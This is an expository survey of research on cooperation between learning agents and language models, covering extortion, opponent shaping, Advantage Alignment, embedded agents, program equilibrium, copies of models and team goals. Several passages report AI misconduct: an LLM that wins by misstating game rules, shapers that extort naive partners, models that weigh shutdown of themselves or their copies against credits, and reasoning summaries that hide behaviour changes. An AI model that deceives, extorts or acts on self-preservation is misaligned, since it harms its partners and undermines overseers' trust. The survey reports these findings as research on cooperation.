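Extorters need not stay stuck if they can also learn. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) studied agents that play a series of games against the same partner and remember every game. A naive partner updates its policy between games. The learning-aware agent updates only after the whole series, to increase its total reward, so it can learn that giving up reward now will change how its partner plays later.

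In their account, a learning-aware agent that trains with naive learners develops a policy that extorts them, even if it starts by always defecting. When two agents with such policies then train against each other, both learn to cooperate. Cooperation also emerges without these separate stages if learning-aware agents train in a group that includes naive learners, but learning-aware agents that train only with each other keep defecting against each other.

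The second step follows from the incentives that Press and Dyson described. An extorter rewards its partner modestly for cooperating. Against an extorter with a factor of 3, full cooperation raises a learner's score from 1 to 1.91. When both players are extorters, each has this reason to cooperate more and, unlike Hilbe and colleagues' fixed extorters, can change its strategy in response. The naive learners are needed because they change visibly during a series of games. Learning-aware agents do not update until a series ends, so when they play only each other, they never see that their behaviour can change what a partner learns.

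This account also explains an odd result with LOLA. LOLA agents cooperate when they simulate a few of their partner's learning steps, but both earn little when they simulate many. Meulemans and colleagues found that an agent trained with 20 simulated steps had learned to extort. It was learning to exploit a simulated naive partner that, after so many steps, no longer resembled the real one.

The paper's training method, COALA-PG, doesn't need access to the partner's parameters, as LOLA does. A naive partner usually learns from many games played in parallel, so one move in one game has only a small effect on the partner's next update. That update changes how the partner plays in every parallel game. COALA-PG therefore credits each move with the later rewards from all the games, which adds up the many small effects. Earlier methods gave too much weight to rewards in the current game, and agents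 trained with them defected in the same mixed group.

The method also worked in CleanUp-lite, a two-player video game in which apples grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Cleaning takes time away from picking apples, and players can also freeze each other with a "zap". Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly with each other and zapped less than agents trained by other methods. They extorted naive partners by leaving them most of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than when they played with agents trained by other methods.

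### Cooperation without separate naive learners

Meulemans and colleagues had to build two kinds of agent, one that learned quickly and one that watched it learn. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether one kind of agent could play both roles. A neural network that remembers the whole game can adjust to its partner during play without changing its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Ordinary training changes the parameters more slowly, over many games. Weis and colleagues predicted that the quick adjustment would make agents vulnerable to extortion, and that the slow training would teach them to extort.

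Their agents played games of 100 rounds. Each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other player got −1. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy. The fixed policy had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to work out which kind of partner they had from its moves.

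The researchers trained agents with two algorithms, A2C and Predictive Policy Improvement. A2C is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Predictive Policy Improvement trains a network to predict upcoming actions, observations and rewards, then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favour the actions that turn out better. It adapts a theory of embedded agents, which model themselves as part of the world they predict. Across ten runs from different random starting points, agents trained with either algorithm converged to cooperation with each other.

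Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection. In the first, the agents met the same mix of partners but were told at the start of each game whether the partner was a learning agent and, if not, exactly which fixed policy it followed. In the second, they trained only with another learning agent. The first change is more informative because the partners stayed the same. An agent that already knows its partner's policy has no reason to learn to infer it during play, and without that ability, an extorter can't shape its behavior. The second change is harder to interpret for Predictive Policy Improvement, because the researchers also changed its initial training data. But A2C agents, which had no such data, also defected.

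Weis and colleagues then tested the explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed policies, and it learned to find a good response within a single game. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it by taking the larger share. When they trained two of these extorters against each other, both moved towards cooperation, first within games and then across training. This last stage was less reliable with A2C, where some pairs cooperated at first but later returned to defection, depending on the random seed.

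The experiment removes much of the special machinery from earlier work and resembles how developers train language models, which also learn in context and encounter many kinds of behaviour. But it covers only one game with two players and two actions. The random policies also ensure that agents meet many kinds of partners, including some that reward cooperation, and a language model's training data might not include the same mixture.

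This may not be cooperation in the ordinary sense. It fits the definition used so far, because both agents benefit and each gives up a chance to exploit the other. But each does so because its partner can punish exploitation. The learning-aware agents that Meulemans and colleagues trained cooperate with other learning-aware agents and extort naive learners, without being told which is which. A person who was fair only to people able to retaliate would seem prudent, but few would call them kind. Mutual extortion can produce a stable agreement between agents of similar ability, but it doesn't protect a partner that learns less well.

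### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Unlike small networks, language models have learned from human text and been trained to be helpful, so they might be expected to cooperate. Piche and colleagues tested this with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played three two-player games against itself, and standard reinforcement learning trained each player to increase its own reward.

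The simplest game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. The players state how many of each item they want. If they ask for more of an item than there are, each gets a share in proportion to its request. They do best over time by letting whoever values an item more take it.

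Trust-and-Split uses ten coins and adds private information and conversation. Each player gets a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other, so the players have to talk to find out who values them more. Each sends one message, then both make their claims at the same time. They see the hands and claims before the next round, so each can tell whether the other lied. Each averages 50 per round if they always give the coins to the player who values them more, and 27.5 if both always claim everything.

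Every model that Piche and colleagues trained became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated to some extent at first but stopped during training. In Trust-and-Split, they honestly told each other their hands, and then both claimed all the coins. This honesty did not help, because training had given neither player a reason to use the information for the other's benefit.

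### Advantage Alignment

To change this, Piche and colleagues adapted a method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024). The method assumes that the partner chooses actions by the exp(β*Q*) rule from inverse planning, where *Q* is the reward the partner expects from each action. An agent can therefore influence its partner by changing which actions bring the partner reward and, unlike LOLA, doesn't need to simulate the partner's parameter updates.

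Let *A*¹ₜ be the agent's advantage at step *t*, meaning how much better an outcome was for it than it expected on average, and let *A*²ₜ be the partner's advantage at the same step. The agent's update is proportional to the average over games of

Σₜ γᵗ [ *A*¹ₜ + βγ *A*²ₜ Σₖ<ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ *A*¹ₖ ] ∇ log π¹(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

The final factor is the change in parameters that makes the agent's action *a*ₜ more likely in the situation *s*ₜ. The expression in square brackets sets the size and direction of that change. Its first part, *A*¹ₜ, is ordinary reinforcement learning. In the added part, the sum over earlier steps measures how well the agent has done so far, and γ, a number below 1, makes recent steps count for more. *A*²ₜ measures how good the current outcome is for the partner, and β sets the weight of the added part.

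The signs of the two measures determine what the added part does.

| | Action is good for the partner | Action is bad for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has done well so far | Makes it more likely | Makes it less likely |
| Agent has done badly so far | Makes it less likely | Makes it more likely |

Suppose a cooperative move has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1 for the partner, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the agent's advantage was 1 in each of the last two rounds, the sum over earlier steps is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The total in brackets is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.71, or about 1.04, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. If its advantage was −1 in both rounds, the total is about −2.04 and it becomes less likely to cooperate. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use only the −0.5, so it would discourage cooperation in both cases.

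Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, LOLA contains the same kind of product of advantages. They also proved that the added part vanishes when both agents are at a Nash equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is one such equilibrium, so the method has to lead agents away from it before they settle there.

Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each game, using eight seeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated with copies of itself and lost only the opening round to a partner that always defected. The table gives average rewards per round in the other two games, listing the first-named player's reward first.

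| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator with greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Against greedy partners, the trained model did almost as well as if it had been greedy itself, while unconditional cooperators did much worse. But the trained model also took advantage of those cooperators, especially in Split No-Comm. As with naive learners, the agents reciprocate but take more from a partner that never punishes them.

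In another experiment, a new learner trained against partners that no longer changed. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model run with little reasoning, the learner began to win after about 50 training steps. It sometimes won by misstating the rules. For example, it said that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model went along with this. Against the Advantage Alignment model, the learner could not find a profitable way to cheat and learned to cooperate.

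The method has a serious practical limit. During training, it needs the partner's advantages, which depend on the partner's rewards. A developer who trains copies of one model against each other has these, but two competing companies would probably not share them. After training, the model needs only its own observations. Training was also unreliable, and two of the eight seeds produced greedy behavior. All three runs with a different model, Olmo3, broke down into malformed text, though the researchers had not adjusted the settings for it.

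Most of this evidence comes from two-player games, where an agent always knows whom to reward or punish. An exception is Duque and colleagues' test on Commons Harvest, in which seven players pick apples from bushes that stop producing if they are picked bare. Five copies of the trained agent shared the bushes with two players that over-harvested. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, the Advantage Alignment agent averaged 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94. This agent was the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse. But the result shows that the method can work when players can't easily punish one culprit without affecting everyone else.

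### Shaping a language model through its training

A language model can also use these techniques to exploit another. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of copies of Gemma, a small model with 2 billion parameters. One copy, the naive learner, updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, and its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

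In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners each got 1 per round. When a naive learner played against a shaper, it got 0.10 and the shaper got 3.96. This is harsher than Press and Dyson's extortion, which always leaves the partner with at least the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The naive learner could have secured that much by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and finally cut back again.

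The same method benefited both players when their interests matched more closely. In the Stag Hunt, 90% of naive pairs settled on hunting hare, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper, both players hunted stag and got about 3.96 each. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it valued mutual cooperation most, while its partner's payoffs stayed the same. The partner learned to cooperate and got 2.86 per round instead of 1.

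These games were simple, with a small model answering in a single word, and models that can negotiate in ordinary language may be easier or harder to shape. But the two versions of the prisoner's dilemma differed only in the shaper's payoffs, and the partner ended up with 0.10 in one and 2.86 in the other. Modelling how its partner learns gave the shaper power over it, and how the shaper used that power depended on what its developers had rewarded it for.

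## What happens when each agent is modelling the other back?

The shaper that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained could plan around its partner because the partner wasn't planning around it. When both agents model each other, the modelling has no obvious stopping point. To predict you, I have to predict how you will act on your prediction of me, which depends on what you think I predict about you, and so on.

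### Cutting the regress off

Level-k reasoning, which behavioural economists use to describe how people play unfamiliar games, stops after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 agent follows a simple rule without predicting anyone. A level-1 agent gives the best reply to a level-0 agent, a level-2 agent gives the best reply to a level-1 agent, and so on. Suppose two cars reach a narrow bridge at the same moment. Each would rather cross first than wait, and rather wait than crash. A level-0 car drives on.

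| Level | Expects the other car to | What it does | If both cars are at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No prediction | Drives on | They crash |
| 1 | Drive on | Waits | Both wait |
| 2 | Wait | Drives on | They crash |
| 3 | Drive on | Waits | Both wait |

A car predicts correctly when the other car reasons one step less than it does. Two cars that reason equally deeply always misjudge each other, because they make the same move while each expects the other to make the opposite one. LOLA learners are at level 1, since each assumes its partner is naive, and they misjudge each other for the same reason.

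Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) proposed a more flexible version, the interactive POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that can't see the whole state of the world and assigns a probability to each possible state. In the interactive version, the state also includes the partner's goals and beliefs, which may be about the first agent. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world, and an agent at level *l* also has beliefs about partners at lower levels. The higher-level agent can be unsure how its partner thinks and learn more by watching it.

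The computation grows quickly with depth. If each level considers *m* possible partners, an agent at level *l* has to work through about *m*ˡ models, or 1,000 for ten partners and three levels. The agent also assigns zero probability to a partner that reasons as deeply as it does, so if it meets one, it can't correct its belief however long it observes that partner.

### Predicting yourself as part of the world

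*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) does not use levels. An ordinary Bayesian agent keeps a list of hypotheses about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. The paper's embedded Bayesian agent keeps a list of possible "universes", each describing the environment, the other agents and the agent itself, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else. Weis and colleagues later adapted this idea for agents that infer their partner's type during play.

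Let *w*(λ) be the probability that the agent initially gives to universe λ, and λ(*h*) the probability that this universe produces a history *h* of actions and observations. The agent's overall prediction is the weighted average

ρ(*h*) = Σ *w*(λ) λ(*h*)

At each step the agent applies Bayes' rule twice, first to its own action and then to what it observes. An ordinary Bayesian agent learns about its environment only from the second update. The first update matters when some universes contain a partner that behaves as the agent does, because the agent's decision to cooperate then makes those universes with a cooperative partner more probable. To choose an action, the agent works out the reward it would expect given that it had taken each one, and picks the action with the highest.

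These predictions are reliable if the agent's beliefs give the true universe a probability above zero, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a "grain of truth" in 1993. The agent's predictions of the whole future then converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The total expected prediction error is at most −log *w*(λ), where *w*(λ) is the probability the agent initially gave the true universe λ. If that probability was one in 1,000, the expected error over all time is at most about 10 bits.

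The condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, and the agent's policy depends on its list. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies the other might follow, and agent 1's best policy is not on agent 2's list. Adding it changes agent 2's beliefs, so agent 2 may now prefer a policy that isn't on agent 1's list. Adding that one changes agent 1's beliefs, and the problem starts again. The agents need a list that already includes the best policies of agents who use the same list. A list of every computable universe is not long enough, because an agent that plans perfectly over all of them is not computable.

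Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way round this in 2015 with the reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs. A program can ask it whether some program outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*, and the program being asked about may use the same oracle. This seems to create a paradox, because a program could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong.

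The oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random when the true probability is exactly *p*. In this case it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can answer consistently for all programs at once. Meulemans and colleagues extend the method to embedded agents. If the hypotheses on the list can use the oracle, the list can include agents that reason with that same list, so it contains the grain of truth from the start.

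They then consider such agents playing an infinitely repeated game in which each agent sees all the others' actions and knows its own payoffs. They assume that each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth and give every possible history a nonzero probability. Under these conditions, they prove that for any small ε > 0 there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents play an "ε-subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best reply given its own beliefs, and its probabilities for future play are within ε of the true ones.

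The equilibrium is subjective because the agents have to be right about what happens but can be wrong about what would have happened if they had acted differently. An agent that wrongly expects disaster if it changes course never does so, and never finds out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues show that in more general settings, where agents also have to learn how rewards work, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Agents can therefore predict each other accurately and still behave in almost any way, including remaining in permanent conflict.

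These agents are not computable, so no real machine can run them. They must also all use the same oracle, which Meulemans and colleagues describe as a form of "precomputed consistency". The oracle in effect resolves the regress before the game begins, and models from two competing companies would have nothing like it.

### Playing against a copy of yourself

Embedded agents differ most from ordinary ones when they face partners like themselves. Suppose you play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against a partner who matches your choice with probability *p*. If you cooperate, you get 3 when the partner matches you and 0 otherwise, so you can expect 3*p*. If you defect, you get 1 when the partner matches you and 5 otherwise, so you can expect *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when

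3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, which means *p* > 5/7, or about 71%

If your partner is an exact copy of you, *p* is 1, and you get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If your partner cooperates half the time regardless of what you choose, *p* is one half, and you get an average of 1.5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Choosing this way follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken.

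Agents may not know whether they are copies of each other. Meulemans and colleagues work through a case with slightly different payoffs, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and a lone defector gets 3. Two identical agents play many rounds, and each cares only about the current one. Each assigns probability α to its partner being a copy, and otherwise assumes the partner's policy was drawn independently from the same range of policies. Both start by defecting unless α is above one half. But they defect together every time, which unrelated agents would be less likely to do, so each becomes more confident that it is facing a copy.

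Let *m* be the probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. The agents start cooperating once α is greater than *m*/(1 + *m*), and they never stop. If α is 0.2, they start when *m* falls below 0.25. If too many of the policies they consider would defect forever, *m* never falls far enough and the agents keep defecting. If two pairs of agents reason in the same way but start with different values of α, one pair can end up cooperating permanently and the other defecting permanently. Meulemans and colleagues use Occam's razor to argue for a high α, because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

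### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist objects that your choice doesn't cause your copy's choice. However likely the copy is to cooperate, defecting earns you more, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. On this view, you have no reason to cooperate just because doing so is evidence that the copy will too. Leaving your umbrella at home may be evidence of a dry day, but it doesn't prevent rain.

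Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory suits an agent that acts on the world from outside. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe it is predicting, so its predictions get worse if it ignores what its own choice reveals about similar agents. But a causal decision theorist can use that evidence to predict that the copy will probably defect too, and still defect, so better prediction doesn't settle which action to take.

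In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer gives an argument from his work with Caspar Oesterheld that a causal decision theorist can lose money on average to a good predictor. There are two boxes, and a predictor that is right 75% of the time puts $3 in each box it expects you not to open. You can pay $1 to open one box, or leave both shut. The causal decision theorist reasons that the money is already in place, and that at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. Opening that box therefore seems to be worth at least $1.50 on average, which is more than the $1 fee. But because the predictor is right 75% of the time, the opened box contains $3 only 25% of the time, and the average loss is 25 cents.

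A causal agent can foresee this. If the predictor offers the day before to cancel the game for 20 cents, the agent will pay, even though it could avoid any loss by leaving the boxes shut. An evidential agent leaves them shut. The example is awkward for causal decision theory, but it assumes that the agent can't make itself harder to predict by choosing at random. Conitzer has also constructed a set of bets that guarantees a loss for an evidential agent whose memory is erased between decisions, so these losses don't clearly favour either theory.

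### When agents can read each other's code

The dispute matters less if the partner can inspect your policy before acting, because your choice of policy then affects what the partner does. In program equilibrium, a setting Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player gets at most 1, so even a causal decision theorist has no reason to switch. But the arrangement is fragile, because one extra space in the code is enough to make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other.

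Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed a program, FairBot, whose choice depends on what the other program does rather than how its code looks. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The proof system can establish that if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The system can therefore prove that both cooperate, and both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

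Oesterheld's 2018 version uses simulation. With a small probability, say 10%, the program cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the other program's move against it and copies that move. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but the chain ends after about ten steps on average, and it can only end in cooperation. A program that always defects against this one gets 1.4 on average, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Like level-k reasoning, this cuts off the regress, but at a random depth, so the program doesn't depend on its partner stopping one step earlier.

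These methods are hard to apply to large language models. Reading billions of parameters reveals little about what a model will do, and companies keep the parameters of their best models secret. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Oesterheld suggested that partly readable code is still a fair model of some human organisations. The US Congress, for example, has published rules, and anyone can ask its members what they think.

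Oesterheld and colleagues later showed that agents can also cooperate when they see only a single number measuring how similar they are. Each cooperates if the number is high enough, and an agent that changes its policy to exploit the other lowers the number, which reveals the change. This requires much less information than reading code, but the number has to measure similarity in the relevant behaviour, because two models could give the same answer to almost every question and differ only on whether to cheat.

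### What copies of a model do

Copies of a language model behave alike even without any of these arrangements. In experiments Anthropic published in August 2026, 30 agents running on the same model came online together to build a game, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

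Agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their overall rewards. Anthropic offers these cases as examples, not measured rates, but they count against the hope that similarity will be enough to produce cooperation. The agents' choices matched closely, as the twin argument requires, but the agents seem not to have treated their own choice as evidence about everyone else's. Copies that don't do this can all defect as easily as they can all cooperate.

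Similarity does more damage when agents need to act differently. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. An agent that expected the others to do the same would have seen that flooding the queue could not work.

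Anthropic suggests giving agents a shared forum where they can agree on rules, though it adds that this depends on their prompts and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. Choosing at random can also help. Oesterheld told Filan that when two people keep blocking each other's way, the best solution that treats them alike is for each to pick a side at random until they differ. With two sides, this takes two attempts on average. Language models' output is already somewhat random, but not enough to separate them when 18 out of 30 choose the same name from an almost unlimited supply. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on the same model.

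### Does a model treat its copies differently?

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested whether models favour partners like themselves, and why. They told each model that it had to earn credits by doing tasks, and that each instance had to pay 10 credits per round for upkeep and would shut down permanently if its balance fell below zero. The model then chose between packages that gave different amounts to itself and to another model. Under some packages, one of the two would shut down.

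Perrault and Wilder varied how they described the other model. They could call it a "continuation" or a "fork" of the model, both meaning an instance with an identical copy of the conversation so far. They could also say that it had the same or different weights, similar goals, or a habit of spending its spare credits on video games. In the basic setting, the other model would never learn about the decision. In a second setting, future partners would see the model's choices. In a third, Perrault and Wilder told the model that they would run the evaluation many times and judge it by its average credits, which they expected to encourage cooperation between copies.

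In the basic setting, OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 valued another instance's credits as much as its own if that instance was its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals. It was usually willing to shut down so that its continuation could have 10,000 more credits, but almost never for a fork. The continuation and fork descriptions gave the same facts, so a difference in how well the model could predict the other instance can't explain this. Perrault and Wilder see the result as evidence that the model cares more about instances it considers close to itself.

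Sol may instead have counted the continuation as itself. It was also usually willing to let its continuation shut down in exchange for 100 more credits, as if the two shared one account and only the total mattered. That looks more like a broad form of self-interest than concern for another agent. Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that models may not draw a sharp line between themselves and others.

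When its choices were public, Sol gave others more credits, but it was no more willing to shut down for them. GLM 5.3 was broadly similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone whether or not its choices were public, and would shut down to keep another model running. It was more willing, though, to let the model that played video games shut down.

The third setting comes closest to testing the twin argument, because in the others only one model made a choice, which was how to divide the credits. In the third setting, Sol and GLM became less cooperative, even towards copies of themselves. Fable began to value credits for its own copies more than credits for other models, which would make sense if it expected its copies to choose as it did. The instructions may explain part of the result, since a model told it will be judged on its credits could reasonably conclude that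 it should collect as many as possible.

Perrault and Wilder warn that current models change their behaviour a lot when the framing changes, so these results may not carry over to other situations. The models' explanations of their choices were also not always reliable. Some changes in Sol's behaviour barely appeared in the summaries of its reasoning.

Similarity helps when both agents do best by making the same choice and each takes its own choice as a sign of what the other will do. Anthropic's agents show what happens when the second condition fails, and of the three models Perrault and Wilder tested, only Fable gave any sign of meeting that condition. The causal objection doesn't apply to a company that trains models, because its training decisions do cause the behaviour of every copy. The company could train a model to cooperate with its copies without settling which decision theory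 is correct, but any bad habit it trained in by mistake would also spread to every copy.

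## How do agents keep a shared goal and know when it is met?

Two agents willing to cooperate can still fail if one stops too early or keeps working after the job is done. They need a shared success state, an outcome that each counts as success and knows the other counts as success. The phrase is recent, but computer scientists were working on the problem by 1990 as part of a theory of what makes a group of agents a team.

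*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and the rules of the road, but they are not a team, whereas drivers in a convoy have decided to do something together.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows that a convoy can fail even if each driver sets out intending to do their part. In its example, A intends to lead the way until B knows how to get home, B intends to follow until then, and both know that both intend this. If B recognises a street and now knows the way, he has what he wanted and can pull over. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he can speed off. Even if neither happens, the possibility causes trouble. When B stops with a car problem, A may conclude that B knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop.

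### The joint persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque's solution is that team members owe each other information as well as work. They call the resulting commitment a joint persistent goal. Let *p* be the goal and *q* the reason for pursuing it. In the version that Smith and Cohen (1996) give in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, two agents have a joint persistent goal when three conditions hold:

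1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both want *p* to become true.
3. They mutually believe that each has *p* as a "weak achievement goal", and this lasts until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* can never be true, or that *q* no longer holds.

Mutual belief means that each agent believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. It has the same structure as common knowledge, except that beliefs can be false. An agent has *p* as a weak achievement goal if it is in one of four states:

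- It doesn't believe that *p* is true, and wants it to become true.
- It believes that *p* is true, and wants this to be mutually believed.
- It believes that *p* is impossible, and wants this to be mutually believed.
- It believes that *q* no longer holds, and wants this to be mutually believed.

The goal has to be "weak" so that an agent that privately discovers that *p* is impossible can stop pursuing it but still has a duty to tell its partner. A simpler definition required both agents to keep pursuing *p* until they mutually believed it was over. But an agent has to give up *p* as soon as it discovers that *p* is impossible, even if its partner doesn't know yet. Under the simpler definition, this would mean that the two never had a joint goal.

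Suppose two warehouse robots, one on each floor, are looking for a missing parcel. The goal *p* is that the parcel is at the loading bay, and *q* is that the customer still wants it. The downstairs robot finds the parcel at the loading bay, where a worker has already brought it. The robot can no longer have *p* as a goal to achieve, so the joint persistent goal ends. But under the third condition, the robot still has the goal of making *p* mutually believed, so it sends a message to the robot upstairs.

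Until that message arrives, the upstairs robot keeps searching, even if it suspects that its partner has stopped. This is reasonable because it can count on its partner to tell it if the search becomes pointless. When it gets the message, it stops searching and sends an acknowledgement so that the downstairs robot knows the message arrived. If the customer had cancelled the order, whichever robot learned of this first would have had the same duty to tell the other.

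Smith and Cohen describe how messages create and end commitments to a shared goal. A request followed by a confirmation creates a team. When one agent reports that the work is done and the other believes it, neither has to do it any longer, but each still has to make sure that both know it is done.

One acknowledgement is not strictly enough. If messages can get lost, the upstairs robot doesn't know whether its acknowledgement arrived. Sending more messages doesn't solve this, because the sender of the last one is always unsure whether it arrived. Levesque and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that agents can always reach the correct mutual belief. They also concede that if either agent is suspicious of the other's goals, the two have no mutual belief and so no joint commitment. A joint persistent goal can keep agents working together when they learn different things, provided they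 already trust each other, but it doesn't explain how they come to do so.

### Agreeing on a plan and helping with it

A joint persistent goal specifies when agents may stop, but not how to proceed, so two agents could pursue the same goal in ways that cancel each other out. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) addresses this with SharedPlans, a theory in which group members also agree on a recipe, the set of actions that will achieve the goal. The recipe can be incomplete at first. Each member intends that the group succeed and that the others succeed in their parts.

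Grosz and Kraus's main example is a dinner for which Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know Dan's recipe, but she intends that he be able to make the lasagne. She therefore can't plan to use the only suitable pan when he needs it, and she has to tell him if she notices a conflict. Grosz and Kraus distinguish "intending that" something happen from "intending to" do it. Kate can't intend to do Dan's cooking, but her intention that he succeed may lead her to help him. This gives her a form of concern for Dan, though only within their shared task.

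The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed in 1992 that participants in a shared cooperative activity respond to each other's intentions and actions, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other's efforts. Grosz and Kraus argue that agents who meet their definition have all three features. The two define the plan entirely in terms of individuals' beliefs and intentions, so they don't need to assume that the group has a mind of its own.

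### When is it worth telling the team?

In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe (1997) turned these theories into a working program called STEAM. His earlier software controlled a company of simulated attack helicopters with coordination rules written for each situation, and it failed whenever something happened that its programmers had not foreseen. In one run, the commander ended an engagement and flew home without telling the others. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. Another helicopter destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned an unnecessary detour around it.

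STEAM replaced the special rules with 283 general ones. It represents each team task as a joint goal and records which members' roles the task depends on. If the scout crashes, the team can infer that the scouting task is impossible and look for a replacement. If there is none, the team returns home. In test runs, STEAM avoided almost all of the earlier failures. Tambe reused every rule for a second helicopter mission, but only 38% for simulated football, where the players were bad at recognising when a teammate had failed.

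If agents announced every change to every teammate, they would spend much of their time sending messages. STEAM agents therefore report that a task has ended only if

τ × *C*ₘₜ > *C*_c

where τ is the probability that the others don't already know, *C*ₘₜ is the cost to the team if they don't find out in time, and *C*_c is the cost of the message. Suppose that the upstairs robot would waste 40 minutes searching, and that sending a message costs as much as 1 minute of work. If there is a 90% chance that the upstairs robot doesn't know about the parcel, the left side is 36 and the downstairs robot should send the message. If both robots are at the loading bay and the chance is 2%, the left side is 0.8 and it should stay silent. When an agent suspects that the goal is impossible but isn't sure, it can send a warning instead of telling the team to stop.

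Helicopter teams that always communicated sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages as teams that used the rule. A team that almost never communicated got stuck on the way to its attack position. In the other helicopter mission, a team that sent only one or two messages did fine until Tambe made some helicopters arrive late. The rule is hard to use because agents have to estimate what others know. STEAM made these estimates with rough values such as "low" and "high", and assumed teammates in the same place could see the same things.

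### Learning to coordinate with strangers

Researchers later trained agents to coordinate by trial and error, often by having them play with copies of themselves (self-play). In most of these games all the players get the same score, so they share a definition of success from the start. They still have to learn how to achieve it together, and agents trained by self-play often learn methods that only their copies can follow.

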